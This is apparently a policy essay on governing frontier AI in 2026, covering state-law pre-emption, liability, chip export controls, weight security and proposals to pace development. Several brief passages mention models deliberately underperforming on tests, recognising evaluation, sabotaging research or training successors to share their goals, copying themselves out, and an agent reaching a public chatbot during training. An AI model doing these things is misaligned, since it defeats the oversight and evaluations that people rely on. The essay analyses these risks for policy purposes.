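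Efforts to override state AI laws, known as federal pre-emption, began before this bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state ones. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had written in a December 2025 op-ed that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His group made the same objection to the proposed statement in its comments to the commission, according to Broadband Breakfast.

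The White House has also opposed state bills before they passed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a state frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that differing state rules are especially hard on smaller businesses. His association's economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about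 rules that bind a handful of frontier developers.

Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces the freeze to the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

Giving up state audits for a federal power to halt dangerous models could be a good trade for reducing existential risk if the federal government would use that power, since no state frontier law lets officials halt a model because an audit finds it dangerous. But the Secretary of Commerce serves under the president, and Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). While an administration unwilling to use the power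 is in office, state laws may be the only ones anyone enforces.

In November Trahan outlined a compromise version of the bill that would avoid most of this trade. Stricter state laws would survive, and federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would let them act before a danger becomes imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Neither House bill had become law by early December. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which helps Trahan's version, but Trump could still veto it.

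### Why liability deters extreme harm poorly

Liability doesn't require a regulator to predict anything, because a court decides after the harm, often years later. It relies on evidence about what the developer knew and whether its model caused the damage. If the court wrongly blames the developer, the company pays for harm that someone else caused, and other companies become too cautious. If it wrongly clears the developer, victims go without compensation and companies learn that they can be careless without paying for it. Appeals and later rulings can correct both mistakes over many cases, but not when a catastrophe happens only once.

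Even a court that never made a mistake could collect no more than the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. The firm can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, and everyone else bears at least 99% of the expected harm.

This reduces what the firm is willing to spend on safety. If a safety measure costs $50 billion and halves the risk, it saves the world $500 billion in expected harm but saves the firm only $5 billion, so a firm that cared only about its own money would refuse it. Real executives also care about their reputations and their families, but the law has added almost nothing to those motives. If the harm is human extinction, the firm's expected damages are zero.

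Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay before the catastrophe. A fair premium for $4 trillion of cover on top of the firm's own assets would be $40 billion. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the model and charge less for a safer one, and it could stop a release by refusing cover, much as a licensing agency could. But no insurer could pay $4 trillion. An insurer that would go bankrupt in any catastrophe has the same incentive problem as the firm, and may sell the policy too cheaply. It also has no past catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Insurance should therefore work better for accidents that cause billions of dollars in damage than for existential risk.

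The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays for the larger disaster it risked while it can still pay. Suppose the model in the example has a 50% chance of causing a small accident that shows the same flaw. A $200 billion penalty for that accident would cost the firm an expected $100 billion, ten times what it faces from ordinary liability. If the $50 billion safety measure also halved the chance of the small accident, it would save the firm $50 billion in expected penalties and $5 billion in other damages, so it would be worth buying.

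This repair is the most promising in principle, but American law limits it. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. A near miss that cost its victim $10 million would therefore usually lead to less than $100 million in punitive damages, far less than $200 billion. Judges would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and existential risk is hard to quantify. Some dangerous models may also cause a disaster without first causing a smaller accident that people could learn from.

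Shared liability would make AI developers pay for harm that other developers cause. If five firms worth $1 trillion each shared liability for a catastrophe, $5 trillion would be available to cover it instead of $1 trillion. This wouldn't give a careless firm more reason to be careful, because it still couldn't lose more than it has. But each of the other four would face $10 billion in expected losses from that firm's model and would want to see its test results. American nuclear law has a limited form of shared liability, which requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident exceeds the responsible owner's insurance. An AI version would need exceptions to competition law that let rivals inspect each other but not agree on prices.

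### Promises to halt

A company can also promise to stop even if no law requires it. The best-known pledge of this kind was in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

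Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, since a company that stops also loses revenue and influence it might have used for safety, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. But every developer can make the same argument, so it would justify all of them continuing. The revised pledge also stops applying in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

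OpenAI voluntarily paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But the company chose when to stop and restart, and a two-week pause set it back little compared with an open-ended one. A law that bound every American developer would remove much of Anthropic's reason for continuing, since its closest domestic rivals would have to stop too, but it would not solve the problem of foreign competitors.

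### Capture, entrenchment and outdated thresholds

Companies with billions at stake have strong reasons to influence any official who can stop them, and they may persuade a regulator to see the industry's interests as its own. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and that the industry would therefore put up less resistance to a federal law based on them. The laws aren't necessarily weak, since Illinois still adopted the country's first compulsory audits. This kind of capture would matter more under a licensing system, because a company that won over one office would gain approval for everything it built. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the organisations that assess developers remain independent of the industry, but nobody has proposed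 a similar check on the Secretary who would give the orders.

Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 10% of one that earns $500 million. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it covers only a handful of companies and imposes the heaviest duties on the largest. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, only very large developers would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. That answers the objection for start-ups that build on other companies' models, but a challenger trying to join the leaders would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Compulsory insurance on the scale of the earlier example would be much worse, because only a very large company could afford a $40 billion premium.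 A government that worries about concentrated power should count this as an added risk of the policy.

The objection about outdated thresholds is the easiest to meet, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't meet it. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss a growing number of dangerous models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the under secretary in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it. A one-line amendment would allow both. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million has a similar flaw, because computing gets cheaper as chips improve. But that bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definitions every year and take the models' capabilities into account. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models could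 do with chemical, biological and other weapons.

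## Chip controls and the security of model weights

A government can make it hard for a foreign developer to get chips, even though it can't order that developer to shut down a model. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, so whoever controls their supply has some influence over who can train such a model.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Chips have to be made, shipped and installed, so they are easier to control than research ideas or code, which can cross borders in seconds. Only a few companies can supply the best chips. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

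Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Buying and powering that many chips is hard to hide.

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a handful can often run a single copy. Chip controls therefore mainly affect who can train a dangerous model, and do little to stop someone from running one they have downloaded or stolen.

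### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relaxed the limits in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips carry a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them and hasn't explained why.

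China's government has also kept these chips out. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. At the speed assumed above, they could in principle complete a 10^26-operation training run in about five days.

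Chinese companies could also rent access to Nvidia chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought chips that companies in China could not lawfully buy, then sold those companies computing time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

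The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer is American. The agency will review data-centre applications case by case, so how much the rule restricts this route depends on how many licences the agency grants.

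The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule counts data centres together if they share workloads as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This would probably apply to a company that rented from several data centres, each below the limit, and split one large training run between them.

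The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The agency had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the seller doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also urged Congress to pass a law giving it the power to regulate such sales, apparently because it thought existing law did not.

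Congress is close to tightening the controls itself. The AI Overwatch Act would increase congressional oversight of chip exports, the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would target smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last committee chair whose approval the bills needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but at that point had not yet passed this one.

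### What is known about smuggling

Some banned chips probably reach China, but there is no reliable public count. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that a data centre used by China Telecom contained Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on chips from the same banned generation, Blackwell. If he is right, the controls failed to keep these companies from using the chips, but that doesn't prove smuggling, because the companies could have rented them abroad.

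Rentals and smuggling both lower k, the rate of compliance in the formula, but they need different remedies. Stricter terms for data centres would help against rentals, while reducing smuggling would take more inspectors and a way to locate chips.

### Whether a larger lead lowers the risk

Officials usually defend chip controls as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule also cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Keeping chips from a government that would use them to design weapons could reduce existential risk directly, but a longer American lead reduces it only if American developers use some of the extra time to be careful.

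The extra time may be short. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent. That should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, although Chinese labs recover about half of it through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. Suppose the November rule cuts off all rented computing, that this was a quarter of what Chinese labs had, and that they can't replace it. The ratio then rises from 16 to about 21, which adds only about 1.3 months to the 13-month lead.

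American developers also race each other. Chip controls don't widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, so a company that skips a test because it fears a domestic rival will still skip it. Anthropic's revised safety framework makes a pause depend on a significant lead over competitors, and a lead over Chinese companies alone might not be enough.

Controls could even make American companies less careful, if they lead politicians to treat AI as a contest the country must win. Suppose Chinese developers account for a fifth (1.2 points) of the worked example's invented 6% baseline for loss of control, and American developers account for the rest (4.8 points). If controls remove a quarter of the Chinese share, the risk falls by 0.3 points. But the benefit disappears if controls also raise the American share by slightly more than 6% (to 5.1 points) because companies hurry and officials let them.

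Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the size of the American lead with how long developers test models before using or releasing them. If the lead grows after November 2026 but testing doesn't get longer, the controls probably aren't leading to more caution. It would also be evidence against the effect if legislators kept rejecting safety rules on the grounds that China is catching up, even as it fell further behind. A few months of data wouldn't be conclusive, because other things change at the same time, such as the public's reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

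### Self-sufficiency and the chance of an agreement

Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which American rules can't control. An opinion piece by a former congressman, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), compares the controls to a 1998 law that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and now regrets its effects, because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

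That growth is weaker evidence against controls than it looks, because it came after the United States had agreed to license H200 sales, and China has chosen to keep most of those chips out. China's government seems to want a domestic chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, though the 2022 controls may have persuaded it that it needs one. The controls reduce China's computing power only if they keep out more than they cause Chinese factories to add. Chip counts aren't enough to determine this, because Huawei and Nvidia chips can differ greatly in speed.

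If China becomes self-sufficient in AI chips, the United States will lose sales and will no longer be able to slow Chinese training by withholding chips. Inspectors enforcing any future agreement would also have to monitor a second supply chain.

The remaining worry is that controls make China less willing to negotiate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the November rule. But after Xi Jinping met Trump on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Such a promise is easy to make. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. If Beijing withdrew from safety talks after the next round of controls and returned when they eased, that would be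 much better evidence that controls make it less willing to negotiate.

With the invented numbers from the worked example, a pause treaty in force reduces the risk by 2.28 points, so controls would have to lower the chance of a treaty by about 13 percentage points to cancel their gain of 0.3 points. That would be a large drop, since even a much milder agreement between the two countries had only a 16% chance in the Metaculus workshop. Controls might also make a treaty more likely, because the United States could offer to lift them in exchange for limits on training.

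The larger uncertainty is therefore how chip controls affect American behaviour. They are more likely to reduce existential risk if the US government also requires American companies to use their lead for safety, which it does not currently do.

### Reports from cloud providers

A developer that can't afford 32,000 chips can rent them, so cloud companies are well placed to notice a large training run. The November rule makes limited use of this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies in China own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

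These checks establish who owns the customer but not what the customer is training. A reckless start-up in Texas could rent an enormous cluster without triggering any of them. A rule designed to reduce existential risk would require cloud companies to tell a regulator whenever a customer of any nationality rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. The regulator could then find developers it had never heard of and ask to see their safety frameworks before training finished.

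Such reports would be cheap and wouldn't give China a new reason to build its own chips. But they would miss the largest developers' own data centres, so those companies would need to report directly. Malaysia has announced a related requirement for data centres there to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. This would help reveal large clusters but not what they are used for.

### Location checks on chips

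The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. Ways to detect diversion include inspections, statements from the company that owns the chips, and signals from the chips. A signal's travel time limits how far away a chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a properly signed reply within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

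The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account.

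Weak inspections could make the law easy to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version from a House committee in March calls for "periodic" audits, which might give smugglers time to move chips back before an inspector arrives. Random visits would be harder to prepare for. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

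A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that a company in Shanghai is using it, so location checks would work best alongside the rental rule. Their effect on existential risk is indirect and probably small for now, though a system that keeps track of chips would also help check compliance with a treaty.

### How progress wears down a compute threshold

Limits based on training compute become weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 ÷ 3²). The table also gives the cost of renting H100s for the final training run, assuming a constant price of $2 an hour.

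| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $0.6 million |

After a year, a new developer could match today's 10^26-operation model using too little compute to be covered by California's main threshold. In a little over two years, the compute needed would also fall below the European Union's stricter threshold of 10^25. The same applies to export controls. The 750 chips that the November rule does not restrict can perform about 10^25 operations in a year, which in two years would almost be enough to match today's model.

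The threefold figure is an assumption, and real progress varies between tasks. The threshold would still cover the leading developers, because they use the savings to do larger runs. It would first miss smaller developers that reach a dangerous level of capability later, and there are more of them each year.

Legislators could divide the compute threshold by three every year, but after five years the rule would cover training runs that cost less than a million dollars. It would burden universities and small firms, most of which build nothing dangerous, and regulators would struggle to check them all. It would be better to use compute only to decide which developers to examine, and to base the heavier duties on tests of what a model can do, though some models may recognise when they are being tested. Compute limits are most useful for delaying the first dangerous models, but they can't keep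 those models scarce indefinitely.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are an ordinary computer file. Anyone who steals them gets the trained model without needing the chips to train it. The thief can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. A theft by a rival government would also erase much of the lead that chip controls are supposed to protect.

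Developers can make model weights harder to steal by giving fewer employees access, encrypting the weights and limiting how fast data leaves the servers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. If the servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit would slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, so weight security addresses loss of control as well as misuse.

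The November rule removed the only US export classification written specifically for model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This probably makes little difference, because the government had never enforced the rule that created the classification, and export licensing doesn't stop spies from stealing weights. Security requirements for developers would matter more. Reporting thefts promptly would help too, but Illinois's reporting rule covers stolen weights only if someone is hurt or killed.

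A binding standard could require developers to prove that their security meets a set level before they train a model above a capability threshold. It would have fewer side effects than chip controls because it wouldn't restrict what other countries can buy. But it would slow researchers, and companies could use it as an excuse to keep auditors out, so the law would need to guarantee auditors secure access. It also wouldn't stop distillation, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers without access to the weights.

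### Open-weight models

Securing a model's weights is pointless once the developer publishes them, because nobody can recall the copies. If someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, the developer can only withhold the next version. Open-weight models also let outside researchers study AI and make it harder for one company to dominate, so banning all of them would have real drawbacks, including for safety.

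Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. If a rule made the leading companies withhold a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, but left other developers free to publish, someone might release an open model with the same ability about four months later. That delay may be long enough to fix some software flaws or warn laboratories, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

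The delay may be somewhat longer in practice, because closed developers often use their best models internally before release, and because open developers learn from the leaders and might slow down if the leaders did. The delay also varies by ability. An average across general benchmarks may not apply to biology, for example, so a regulator should measure the delay separately for each dangerous ability.

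Efficiency gains worsen the gap in coverage. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model four months later with about 7 × 10^25 operations. That developer would then fall below a threshold that covers the first developer, even though only the first can recall its model.

An effective rule against misuse would have to require tests before anyone publishes a sufficiently capable model, however little computing power it took to train. The tests would have to include trying to remove the safeguards, since users can do that at home. But an American rule wouldn't apply in China, where many of the strongest open-weight models are made. Singh reported that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. That could keep American companies from using them, but it wouldn't stop someone planning an attack from downloading a copy.

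## Slowing development in one country

Chip controls mainly slow foreign developers, but a government can also slow the companies it regulates at home. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means controlling how soon companies develop AI above a given capability. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

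### What the extra time is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) argues that people who called for a pause early on had no good answer for how the time would be used. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or to act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about alignment, or making a system pursue its makers' aims. Present models can do both, so there is now much more to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

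Amodei changed his mind partly because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its own successors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

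If he is right, institutions are reacting too slowly. The voluntary White House Accord was signed eleven weeks after the attack ended, which is between a fifth and two fifths of the time he thinks remains. A slowdown would give officials longer to act on each warning before a more capable model repeats the failure.

The value of a slowdown also depends on when laws take effect. The first audits under the Illinois act begin in 2028. If a dangerous model would otherwise arrive in late 2027, a six-month slowdown would let auditors check the developer's safeguards first. If the model wasn't due until 2032, the same slowdown would add little to what the audits could do.

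### The levers

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It describes four options that the US government could impose on American companies. The group calls them tentative. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow development directly, one by limiting the use of AI to build better AI and the other by stopping models that outgrow their safeguards.

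| Lever | What it restricts | How to measure it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Auditors check that all computing serves outside customers | Do research through a customer it controls |
| Minimum shares of computing | Computing left for capability research | Auditors check what the chips are doing | Pass off capability research as safety work |
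| Waiting period | Use of the newest models to build better ones | Training dates and records of internal use | Improve models in steps too small to count |
| Capability threshold | Training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | Benchmarks and other tests | Train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Risk cap | Any activity that assessors find too dangerous | Outside assessors estimate the risk | Withhold evidence from the assessors |
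| Release delay | Sale of a finished model | Release dates | Keep using the model internally |

Lifland and colleagues regard the temporary pause as a stopgap. Their second option would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. If a company now uses half of its computing for research and training (a hypothetical figure), it would have at most a tenth as much left for improving its models.

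Auditors would struggle to decide what counts as safety research, so they would check that the company publishes all code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company is unlikely to publish its best methods for making models more capable, so it would have less reason to pass off capability work as safety research. But Chinese developers could also read everything published, and some safety research also makes models more useful. The 5% would also achieve more each year as companies bought more chips and found better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the minimums.

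The waiting period would delay the use of new models for AI research, which is the source of the recent speed-up. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposal would exempt safety work. During the wait, people could study the model before it influenced its successor. The wait would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

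Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the shorter wait would delay automation if it began in January 2027. In the median case, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule would cover every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of modest upgrades and use each one immediately.

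For the last principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could block a company from training or using a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, he proposes no specific values. Capability thresholds target the danger itself, and they still apply if better algorithms let companies build equally capable models with less computing. But nobody knows how to judge reliably whether safeguards are good enough, which is one reason Lifland would rather cap the computing used for AI research. Auditors could help enforce such a cap by counting chips, even if experts disagreed about the risk.

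A risk cap requires the hardest judgment. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting a company to less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company at that limit every month would create a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). They consider a well-run risk cap ideal because companies would gain from choosing safer algorithms, even if these were ten times less efficient. But they acknowledge that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the subjective risk assessments.

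Most of these measures depend on outsiders being able to see what happens inside a company. An evaluator can't enforce a waiting period, for example, without seeing which model a researcher is using. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi, a blogger who follows AI policy, writes that the leading developers aren't giving such evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

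### Perplexity as a measure of progress

A capability threshold needs a measure that different companies can share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that it didn't see in training. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

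Log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p* over all tokens

Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has perplexity 4. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would score 1.

Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, measured on the company's internal code. The table converts some of them into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

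| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tested on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

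Small improvements in prediction came with very large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

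He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI much better. One milestone might be a replacement for the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

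On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave the idea broader support in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify who would enforce the limits.

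Pachocki concedes several problems with perplexity. Developers test on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because text is partly unpredictable. Close to that minimum, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence.

Pachocki's most damaging concession is that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A company that reached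 such a limit today could stop pretraining and use its computing power for reasoning instead. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, which would have to capture the advances that perplexity misses.

Perplexity still has an advantage over training compute. A METR employee quoted by thezvi points out that much of recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently. A compute threshold misses those gains, while perplexity can register the ones made in pretraining. Verification is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't check scores that OpenAI calculates on its own private code. A regulator could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's model on it, scoring per character so that differences in how models divide text into tokens wouldn't matter.

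### What companies have done voluntarily

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. By 25 September it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman say it did so for safety and security work, at "a real competitive cost". According to InfoCom, TechCrunch linked that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

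Anthropic's slowdown was narrower. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. He said it would use the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

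The company is also trying out its own waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

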